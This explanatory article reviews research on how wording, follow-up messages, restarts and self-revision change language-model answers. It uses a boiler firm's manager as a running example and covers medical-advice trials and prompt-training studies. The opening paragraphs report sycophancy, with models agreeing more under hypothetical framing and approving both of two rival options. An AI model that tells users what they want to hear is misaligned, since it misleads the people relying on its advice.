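The main exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently raised sycophancy scores. The increase was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than rerunning the same prompt did. This difference was less clear in the other two tests.

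The design implies about 12,000 answers, all derived from seven original prompts. Repeating a prompt twenty times can measure a model's response to it quite precisely, but doesn't show how the model would respond to a different prompt. The finding about hypothetical framing comes from three prompts, so one unusual scenario could have produced much of it. The study also had 78 combinations of variation and test, of which about four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The team acknowledged that using so few prompts limits how far its results generalise. Hypothetical framing deserves a larger test, but this result is too weak to justify a rule for users.

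### Typing errors, tone and medical advice

People's writing also reveals something about them. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They gave the messages to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a specialised medical model, then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home. The table shows how much more often this advice changed when the researchers altered a message than when they reran the original.

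| Alteration | Change in either direction (points) | Change towards less care (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or colloquial language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage, but that range counts changes in both directions. The average shift towards self-management was about 5 points, and for typing errors alone it was too small to distinguish from chance. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites an earlier test in which misspellings barely affected GPT-4's answers to medical questions. Dramatic language therefore seems a bigger risk than poor spelling.

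A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found errors in the opposite direction. It compared five models with practising doctors, and most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. Changing the tone or gender often raised the rate further. GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view in 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than individual doctors did (90.5%), but its agreement fell by 10 points when the patient's language became more colourful.

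A language model had rewritten the messages, so some of the changes could have altered the medical meaning. To check this, the researchers looked only at cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the alterations, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. The doctors' accuracy hardly changed, as expected, because these cases were selected for their stable judgment.

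A model should ideally still consider tone, because an anxious patient may exaggerate symptoms and a dismissive one may play them down. *BayesBench* (2026) describes models that could infer a patient's style from the messages but did not reliably use it to correct their estimates of urgency.

Neither study led by Gourabathina included a leading model of 2026, so it is unknown how often current models still make these mistakes. Parikh's results make it unwise to assume they have stopped. Patients can reduce the risk by stating plainly what their symptoms are, when they began and how severe they are. They should still seek care if symptoms get worse, even if a chatbot advised staying at home.

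### Checks before relying on an answer

The simplest precaution is to withhold the opinion but keep the facts behind it. The manager should include the engineers' reasons for leaving but omit "I'm convinced". If the opinion is already in the conversation, the manager needs to start a new chat to ask the question neutrally.

Asking for the opposing case can uncover objections that the first answer left out. This request steers the model too, since a model told to argue against the contractor will find something to say whether or not the contractor is a good idea. It is more useful to ask for both cases and for the facts that would decide between them:

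> Make the strongest case for the contractor and the strongest case for the pay rise. Then tell me which facts would settle the choice, and which of them I haven't given you.

The manager can also reverse the question and compare the answers, asking "Should I hire the contractor?" in one chat and "Should I give the pay rise instead?" in another. A yes to both would mean that the model considers either option acceptable, not that it prefers one. This is common. When Parikh asked about each option in turn, with questions such as "Should I go with Luna?", the models answered yes 71% of the time on average. Approving exactly one option every time would have produced 50%, so they must have approved both at least 42% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, which answered yes 84% of the time, the minimum is 68%.

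If the two answers conflict, the framing may not be the cause. The models that Yun and colleagues tested contradicted themselves almost as often when the wording stayed the same. The manager should therefore ask each version a few times before blaming the wording, and compare the reasons as well as the verdicts. If a reason appears under both framings, such as the number of weekends each engineer works, the manager can check it without the model.

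## Deciding whether to follow up, try again or start over

Suppose the boiler firm's manager asked the bare question about keeping staff and got the short essay on pay, recognition and flexible hours. The manager can correct the answer in the same conversation, ask the model to criticise and revise it, run the same prompt again, or start a new conversation with a fuller prompt.

| Move | Cost | Fault it suits |
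|---|---|---|
| Correct the answer in the same chat | One message, but the old answer stays in the prompt | A local fault in a sound draft, such as its length, its tone or one wrong figure |
| Ask the model to criticise and revise | One message, and the risk that a right answer becomes wrong | A mistake that the model can find by checking against a clear rule |
| Run the same prompt again | Almost nothing, apart from reading a second answer | An unlucky draw |
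| Start a new chat with a fuller prompt | Time to write it, and the loss of anything useful in the old chat | A missing fact or wrong assumption that shaped the whole answer |

Running the prompt again is also a quick way to find the cause of a fault. If the second answer doesn't have the fault, it was probably due to chance. If both answers dwell on pay because the prompt didn't include the engineers' reasons for leaving, a third is unlikely to do better. The rerun has to start from the original message, either in a new chat or with the product's regenerate button, because typing "try again" under the first answer makes that answer part of the prompt.

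### What the AI Fluency Index counted

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 on Claude.ai, the company's chat website. A language model recorded which of 11 behaviours each conversation contained. Anthropic regards these behaviours, such as clarifying the goal, giving an example or checking a fact, as signs of skilled use. In 85.7% of the conversations, the user built on earlier replies to refine the work. These conversations contained an average of 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Users questioned the model's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations with refinement and in 3.2% of those without.

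On this basis Anthropic advises users to treat a first reply as a starting point. That may be good advice, but the figures don't show that refinement improves answers, because nobody scored the answers. A poor reply may lead a user to question the reasoning and ask for changes. A long conversation also gives the user more chances to show each behaviour on the list. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings are correlational and that a common factor, such as task complexity, could explain them. The sample also included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out users who got a good answer to one message and stopped.

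A more worrying result in the Index concerns the 12.3% of conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an app. Users clarified their goal more often in these conversations (64.0% against 49.3%), but they checked facts less often (5.5% against 9.2%) and pointed out missing context less often (15.8% against 21.0%). A polished appearance may discourage checking. Users may also have run the program or shown the document to a colleague, which Anthropic could not see. Someone who hasn't checked an answer is in a poor position to decide what to do about it.

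### Instructions split over several messages

For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and three colleagues ran a better test of following up. They gave models the same information in one message or in several, and scored the results. They took about 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and later messages give the rate, the target and the melting.

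A language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The 15 models tested included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model o3. Each model received every instruction ten times in each form, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Splitting the instructions lowered scores by 39% on average, and every model did worse on every task. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the loss came mainly from spreading the pieces over several messages. The scoring even favoured the split conversations, because a model could answer after each message and got credit for its best attempt.

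Laban and colleagues then asked how much of the loss came from reduced ability. They defined a model's aptitude as its score in a good run (the 90th percentile of the ten) and its unreliability as the gap between that score and its score in a bad run (the 10th percentile). Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 points in good runs and from 68 to 24 in bad ones.

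This division is less clear than it looks. In four of the six tasks an answer either passes or fails, so a model that succeeds in six runs out of ten scores 100 in its good run and 0 in its bad one. Any middling success rate therefore counts as high unreliability. Still, models often solved a task from the split messages in one run and failed in another, which is a reason to try again before concluding that the model can't do it. Lowering the temperature doesn't fix this inconsistency. At a temperature of 0, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs shrank to 2.8 points with full instructions but remained about 30 points in split conversations.

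The table shows what restating the information recovered on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per message | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |
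| One piece per message, then all of them restated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss and slightly less of GPT-4o-mini's. A rough comparison suggests that starting over would have worked better for GPT-4o, even though the restatement also included the information that its earlier answers were wrong, which a new conversation would not have. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of the split conversations, and the final restatement corrected about 43% of those failures. When it got all the pieces in a single message, it failed only 9.1% of the time. Even if those failures were all on problems it had also failed in the split conversations, a new conversation would have corrected about 78% of the original failures.

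In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's score on bad runs fell from 81 to 38 points when the researchers divided each instruction between just two messages. These instructions were unusually complex, with eight separate requirements each, so the drop would probably be smaller for a simple request.

Translation was an exception. When the model received a German document two sentences at a time, its translations scored about as well as when it received the whole document at once. The model can translate new sentences without redoing the earlier ones, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the entire answer.

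### Tests on newer models

The models in that experiment are now dated. As Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, the award committee discussed this but judged that the conclusions still applied to leading models. Laban's team has since repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

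*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports a separate test with 627 split instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, lost 13.7 points out of 100, compared with 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest with full instructions, yet lost more than Luna when they were split. The researchers limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which may have handicapped models that reason at length. Neither set of tests includes the flagship models released since, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

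Access to documents doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that looking up documents improved models' answers, but that every lookup method it tested still did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 for the first question in a thread to 59.0 for later questions. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the conversation itself may not have caused the whole drop.

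Developers can reduce the loss through training. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026), rewarding models for holding back when they lacked the information to answer raised performance in split conversations from 62.6% to 75.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that a model can largely close the gap by learning from the answers it gives when the prompt is complete. Users may therefore need to restart conversations less often with future assistants.

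### How earlier replies get in the way

In the snowball problem, a model given only the rate and the target may answer three hours, because 60 divided by 20 is 3. The next message adds that eight snowballs melt each hour, which makes the right answer five hours, but the three-hour answer is already part of the prompt. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong attempts. Telling the models in the system prompt to expect incomplete instructions raised scores by only about 1%.

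Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models do worse over several turns because of a mismatch between what the user means and what the model infers, rather than a lack of ability. Models score well when they get the same pieces of the request in one message, which supports this explanation, but if a model could abandon a wrong guess more easily, its scores would also drop less.

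To measure the harm done by old replies, Li and colleagues replaced each one with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On the pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 50.9% of the failures into successes but 14.7% of the successes into failures. The average gain over all tasks was only 2.7 points. Replacing the replies helped most when the model had to issue commands to other software, where scores rose by 22.3 points. It lowered scores for writing code by 13.3 points, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. Some of these reversals were due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential edits to single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

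Real conversations are less extreme than these simulations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined 150 chats in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* and found that GPT-5.2 wrongly carried something over from earlier replies in about 14% of its answers. In one example, a user asked for code that analysed data with one method, then later asked for a different method. A model copied a setting from the old code that was unsuitable for the new code. But 36.4% of the users' later messages could be answered without any of the earlier conversation, so old mistakes had less chance to affect the answers.

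The same researchers found that replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers at least as good as those based on the full transcript. Deleting the whole conversation history made answers much worse. A new chat should therefore include the user's facts and any earlier result worth keeping.

Anthropic's advice to stay in the conversation is compatible with Laban's advice to leave it. Following up is usually better than accepting an answer that lacks an important fact, but stating all the facts at once is usually better still than adding them one by one. When the manager mentions that two engineers blamed weekend call-outs, the second answer will probably improve on the first, but the model may just add a paragraph about call-outs to its existing plan for pay and recognition. If the first prompt had included the reason, the model might have built the plan around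 weekend work.

A user may have supplied many facts by the time a restart looks sensible. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then taking the result to a new chat. Since the model may mix in its own guesses, a more careful request would be:

> List every fact, limit and preference I have given you in this conversation. Leave out your own suggestions and anything you assumed.

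The manager should read the list before using it, because a wrong item will cause the same problems in the new conversation as it did in the old one. Many chat products also let users start over by editing their first message, which removes the replies that followed it.

### Asking the model to check its own work

Asking a model to check its answer gives it no new facts, so it has to find any mistake with the same knowledge that produced it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected its answers on general tasks by prompting itself for feedback, but correction did work well when reliable feedback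 came from outside.

Outside feedback could be an error message from running a program, a passage from a source or a sum on a calculator. Suppose the model prices the weekend contractor at £4,800 a year because it treated the £400 as a monthly charge. The user can point out the mistake by replying, "The price is per weekend, so multiply it by 52." If the user only asks "Are you sure?", the model has to guess what is wrong and may change a part of the answer that was right.

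Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for whether unaided revision pays. Let *A* be the share of first answers that are right, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by:

(1 − A) × R − A × H

Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89.3% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong, but accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because it had about eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. At those rates, revision helps only if the model's initial accuracy is below about 87%. Revision is therefore more likely to help a user who asks for it only after noticing a mistake than a program that requests it every time.

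Zhang reports results for 82 combinations of 29 open models and three tests, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. Some gains were large, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% on school mathematics problems, but Pushkin and colleagues measured 67.3% for the same model on the same test with a plain prompt. Something evidently hampered the first attempt in Zhang's experiment, and the second may mainly have given the model another chance to work through the problems.

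The wording of the request matters too. All five of Zhang's revision prompts lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, but the drop was smallest with a neutral prompt and larger with those that pressed the model to change its answer. So "Check this, and keep it if it is right" is safer than "This is wrong, fix it", unless the user knows the answer is wrong.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent evidence in favour of self-revision, using tasks where a second look seemed likely to help. One was a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score on it from 60.7% to 82.9%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. But on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong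 to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, which already scored 84% on those questions, gained only about one percentage point.

So the pessimism of 2023 no longer holds for tasks that a model can check against explicit rules. Asking for a revision may also fix less, because reasoning models can correct themselves before they answer. This would fit Anthropic's advice to stop telling Claude Opus 5 to check its work. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing or programming, and their results are of little use for judging advice on keeping staff, where no rule identifies the right answer. The manager can still make part of the question checkable: "Check that the yearly cost is 52 times the weekend price and that the plan stays under £24,000."

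### A short decision procedure

No study has compared all four moves on the same disappointing answers, so this order is a judgement drawn from separate results.

1. Check anything that a test, a source or a calculator can settle. If the answer fails, give the model the result of the check in the same chat.
2. If the draft is sound but has a local fault, name the fault and say what to keep. "Cut this to 100 words but keep the yearly cost" is enough.
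3. If the answer relies on a wrong assumption or lacks a fact that would change the whole of it, start a new chat with everything in one message. Do the same if two corrections have failed. Two is a rule of thumb that nobody has tested.
4. If the prompt already contains what a competent person would need, run it again once or twice from the start and keep the best answer. For a choice among ideas, ask for several in one reply instead.
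5. If a full prompt keeps producing the same fault in new chats, stop rewording it. Try a stronger model or a higher effort setting, or do that part of the work without the model.

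## Comparing what users obtain with what the model can do

Suppose the boiler firm wants a chatbot that tells customers whether a fault needs an engineer tonight. In a *model-only test*, the manager would write the prompts, using fault reports from the firm's own engineers, and score the model's answers. In a *user test*, customers would describe the fault in their own words, and the manager would score what they decided to do. The customers might do much worse than the model did in the first test, because they could leave out an important fact or misread a correct reply.

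Most experiments on wording test a model without involving users. Expert evaluators look for the best a model can do, so their results are an even weaker guide to what ordinary people will get from it.

### A trial of medical advice

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. The University of Oxford team released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a level of care, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

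VentureBeat describes one of the ten scenarios, in which a 20-year-old student develops a crippling headache on a night out. Looking down hurts, which is an important detail, and he has just finished stressful exams, which is a distraction. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke with bleeding around the brain, and needs emergency care.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from VentureBeat and The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, both of which reported on the preprint.

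| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | At most 34.5% | About 44% |
| People in the control group | 47.0% | No worse than people using a model |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than people without one, although the chatbots alone were almost always right. The models were less accurate at choosing the level of care, averaging only 56.3% correct on their own. Even if every user had supplied all the facts and followed the advice, the users' score would have risen by only about 12 points, so most of their shortfall from a perfect score came from the models' own errors.

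### Where the information went missing

The Oxford team read the conversations to see what had gone wrong. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. At most 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. So roughly half of the loss occurred before the model gave its advice, and the rest between the advice and the user's conclusion.

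When people asked chatbots for health advice, about half of the mistakes appeared to result from missing information, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. One participant with the symptoms of gallstones told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* adds that people tended to give the facts a few at a time. Laban and colleagues found that splitting up complete instructions also lowered scores.

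The press often quotes another pair of conversations to show that tiny changes of wording can be dangerous. Both participants told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room. The other said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

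But these messages differ in content as well as wording. The second says that the pain came on suddenly, a medical fact that the first leaves out and that GPT-4o cited in its warning, and it also asks what to do. Each conversation happened only once, so run-to-run variation may also have contributed. The pair is better evidence that patients don't know which facts matter. A doctor would have asked the first patient how the headache began, and Andrew Bean, the paper's lead author, told The New York Times that chatbots should ask such questions too.

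The other half of the loss occurred after the model replied. A GP on the team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the right diagnosis was often somewhere in the conversation, but participants did not always notice or remember it. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and users adopted about 1.33, of which only a third were correct. Picking 1.33 of 2.2 suggestions at random would keep any given one about 60% of the time. If a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations, random picking would have kept it in about 40% of all conversations. This comparison is rough because the figures don't all cover the same conversations, but it suggests that users had little idea which suggestions to believe.

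These problems did not appear when a second model played the patient. The researchers told it to use lay language, keep its messages short and avoid medical knowledge, yet the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A company that tests a chatbot only on simulated users would probably overestimate how well it works for real users.

The participants were acting out an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The researchers used the models without the instructions that a product such as ChatGPT adds, and tested no reasoning models. OpenAI told The New York Times that it has since retired the version of GPT-4o used in the trial, and that its current models are much better at health questions and ask a follow-up question about six times as often. The GP on the Oxford team replies that studies of newer models show the same problems, but gives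 no figures. More questions from the model should recover some of the missing facts, but they would do less for a user who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

### A better model or a better prompt

When people get better results from a new model, the improvement may come entirely from the model or partly from changes in how they prompt it. Jahani and colleagues, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, separated these two effects in two experiments with image generators. They randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, to its stronger successor DALL-E 3, or to DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt first. Participants did not know which model they had or that GPT-4 might rewrite their prompts.

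In the first experiment, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target image. In the second, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family-owned brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Everyone had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best-performing fifth earned triple the $4 fee. The generators had no memory of earlier prompts.

The researchers scored the copies by the similarity of their embeddings to the target's, and averaged ten images per prompt to reduce the effect of chance. For the logos, a small language model judged nearly 21 million pairs. They then ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. If *Q*(*m*, *p*) is the average quality when model *m* receives prompts *p*, the total gain splits into two parts:

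Q(new, new prompts) − Q(old, old prompts) = [Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)] + [Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)]

The first bracket marks the gain from using the better model with the same prompts. The second marks the further gain from the prompts people wrote when they had the better model.

| | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
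| Share due to the better model | 51% | 93% |
| Share due to different prompts | 48% | 7% (may be chance) |
| Effect of automatic rewriting on the gain | Cut it by 58% | Raised it by 3% (may be chance) |

People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24% longer in both experiments. The extra words added detail, since nouns and adjectives still made up about the same share of the text. Nobody had told the participants to write more, and they seem to have learned within a single session that the model could use the detail.

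The estimate that prompts supplied half of the gain is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval from less than a tenth of the total gain to about nine tenths. The split also depends on whether the calculation changes the prompts or the model first. When the researchers gave DALL-E 2 the prompts written for DALL-E 3, its images did not reliably improve, so changing the prompts first would have attributed almost none of the gain to them.

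Jahani and colleagues think prompting mattered less for logos because the task was open-ended. A simpler reason may be that the logo brief was already a written description, which participants could more or less copy into the prompt. The target image was a picture that they had to put into words, and the prompt was the only way to convey it to the model.

That would also explain why automatic rewriting made the results worse. GPT-4 was given the user's prompt but not the target image, so any detail it added was a guess. Guessed details may improve a new logo for a brewery, but they get in the way when the user is trying to copy a specific image.

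The percentages can't be applied to chatbots that write text, because the experiments covered only one upgrade of one kind of generator, and a text assistant can remember the conversation, ask questions and accept corrections. The distinction between the tasks probably still applies. If the boiler firm's manager wants a rota that fits six engineers' contracts, only the manager can supply the terms, and a tool that silently expands the prompt might invent some. The same tool would do little harm if the manager wanted a slogan.

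### Educated prompts and educated answers

If prompting matters, we might expect educated people to get more from a model. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), the January edition of the company's Economic Index, appears to support this. It covers a million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's prompts, and made the same estimate for the replies. The averages for prompts and replies had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

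The correlation shows that Claude tends to match the level of the person it is talking to, which is often what that person wants. It does not measure the quality of the answers, so it does not support Anthropic's suggestion that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be," or the heading The Decoder used in its report, "Better prompts lead to better answers".

Even the match between prompts and replies may owe more to the topic than to how people write. In the same data, both prompts and replies about software development required about 13.8 years of schooling, while those about managing everyday life required between 9.1 and 9.4. If every software conversation scored 14 on both sides and every personal one scored 9, a country where 20% of conversations are about software and the rest are personal would average 10 for both prompts and replies, and a country where 60% are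 about software would average 12 for both. The national averages for prompts and replies would match perfectly even if writing in a more educated style changed nobody's answer.

Averages also hide differences between individuals, so a correlation across countries is usually much stronger than one across single conversations. Because Claude made both estimates, any tendency to overrate the difficulty of certain languages or subjects would raise both.

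Anthropic's own measure of success doesn't show an advantage for educated prompts. Countries whose prompts needed more schooling had lower success rates. US states showed the opposite pattern, but it was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for other factors, such as income and the type of use. On Claude.ai, the success rate was about 70% for types of task that needed less than a high-school education and 66% for those at college level. These figures don't show that plain prompts work better either, because Claude judged the success and educated users may choose to ask about harder problems.

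People choose different tasks when they use a model, but an experiment can give everyone the same one. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem and randomly decided who could use an AI assistant. The assistant improved everyone's performance, and less-educated people gained substantially more, so a high level of education was not needed to benefit from it. The researchers still think that education affects how well people use the tool.

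Experience with the tool may matter more. *Learning curves* (2026), the March edition of Anthropic's Index, found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same kind of task, and 4 after further controls for model, country and type of use. The longer-term users may have learned to prompt better, but people who got poor results may also have left before Anthropic took its sample. Like the AI Fluency Index, the study was observational, so it can't establish that experience caused the difference.

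To test whether learned phrasing improves an answer, a researcher would have to write the same request in a plain style and a learned one, keep the facts identical, and have people score the answers without knowing which style produced each one.

### Whether training helps

Untrained users write very short prompts. Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, asked 300 people to find out about screening for breast or prostate cancer from one of three chatbots, and the median prompt was seven words long. According to *Prompt Coach* (2026), which describes an automated tutor, professional software developers made their intentions clear but tended to omit constraints, unusual cases and context.

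The 300 people were taking part in a randomised trial of a reminder that they needed to know their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were. Half of them saw the reminder. Everyone could send up to four messages. Raters who did not know who had seen the reminder scored the answers against two standards for health information.

Without the reminder, answers earned about 17% of the available points on one standard and 13% on the other. The reminder raised both scores reliably but modestly, accounting for about 4% to 5% of their variation, and answers remained well below both standards. Prompts grew by only about one word on average, from 7.3 to 8.2, so the benefit probably came from asking about different things.

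This is good evidence that telling people what to ask for can help, because the researchers chose at random who saw the reminder. But it doesn't show that prompting skill helps in general, because the reminder told people to specify the benefits, harms and probabilities that raters gave points for. The chatbots were also weak models from 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers wrote expert prompts for the same models in a separate test, scores rose much further, but ChatGPT and Gemini still scored below half the maximum.

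The evidence for longer courses is weaker. Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, taught 107 people with little or no experience of ChatGPT one of three sets of guidelines. One set came from the researchers, one from earlier literature and one from ChatGPT. Participants had three conversations before the training and three after it, each time asking ChatGPT to teach them about the dangers of social media. Because every group received training, any improvement could have come from practice in the first three conversations alone.

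The developers who spent an hour with Prompt Coach raised their average prompt score from 63.0 to 71.7 out of 100. A language model with the same set-up as the tutor's prompt evaluator gave the scores, so the developers had learned to write prompts that this evaluator rates highly. The comparison doesn't show whether they got better code.

Some randomised trials combine training with access to the model. In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, one group of doctors had five minutes of training in ChatGPT and then used it, while the other had five minutes of training in searching the medical literature and then used ordinary internet search. Any difference between the groups could come from ChatGPT itself, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

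Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. How much people improved depended on their skill at drawing out, filtering and checking the model's answers, not on their grades or what they already knew. They recommend short training in that skill, but they observed who had it rather than assigning it at random, so skilled people may have differed in other ways. Their emphasis on filtering and checking fits the Oxford trial, where half of the loss came after the model had replied. Most of the training described here was about writing the prompt.

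### Measuring a chatbot in use

The boiler firm can use prepared prompts to test whether the chatbot can identify urgent faults. To learn whether customers are better off with it, the firm would have to collect customers' actual first messages, note which facts were missing, and check whether the chatbot asked for them and whether the right advice appeared anywhere in the conversation. It would also have to ask customers afterwards what they understood and what they did. Each step would show the firm a different way to improve the chatbot. If customers forget to mention the smell of gas, the chatbot should ask about it, and if the warning doesn't appear until the fourth paragraph of a reply, it should be moved to the start.

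The firm also needs a comparison group. In the Oxford study, the chatbot users' score of 34.5% might have looked like a modest benefit if there had been no control group, which scored 47.0%. The firm could randomly assign some customers to the chatbot and others to its existing phone line, then compare how many urgent faults each group reported in time and how many unnecessary visits the engineers made. A single accuracy figure would count both kinds of error equally, even though missing an urgent fault could kill someone and an unnecessary visit only wastes an evening.

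A trial with real customers would show how they describe faults in their own words, but it would include few dangerous cases. If one fault in 200 is dangerous, a trial with 1,000 customers would include about five, too few to compare the groups. The firm would do better to start with volunteers and invented scenarios, as the Oxford team did. It could then include as many gas-leak scenarios as it needs, and nobody would get hurt if the advice was wrong.

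## Testing whether one wording is better than another

Suppose the boiler firm's manager has two prompts, A and B, for the chatbot that identifies urgent faults. On 200 old fault reports, the chatbot gives the right advice 70% of the time with prompt A and 75% with prompt B. Prompt B may really be better, but the gap could also come from chance or from how the manager marked the answers. How much the manager should doubt the result depends partly on how much difference wording usually makes, and researchers disagree about that.

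### Large gaps in early tests

Researchers usually measure prompt sensitivity on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. They put the questions into several *templates*, which supply the standard text around each question, and compare the scores.

The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarises the best-known early results. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues ran more than 6.5 million test instances on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing could change which model scored highest. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, so a larger model did not solve the problem.

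The 76-point gap is the largest that Sclar and colleagues found, not a typical one, and all three results come from models that are now old. The results still caused alarm because they implied that a benchmark score might depend as much on the template as on the model.

### How much the scoring added

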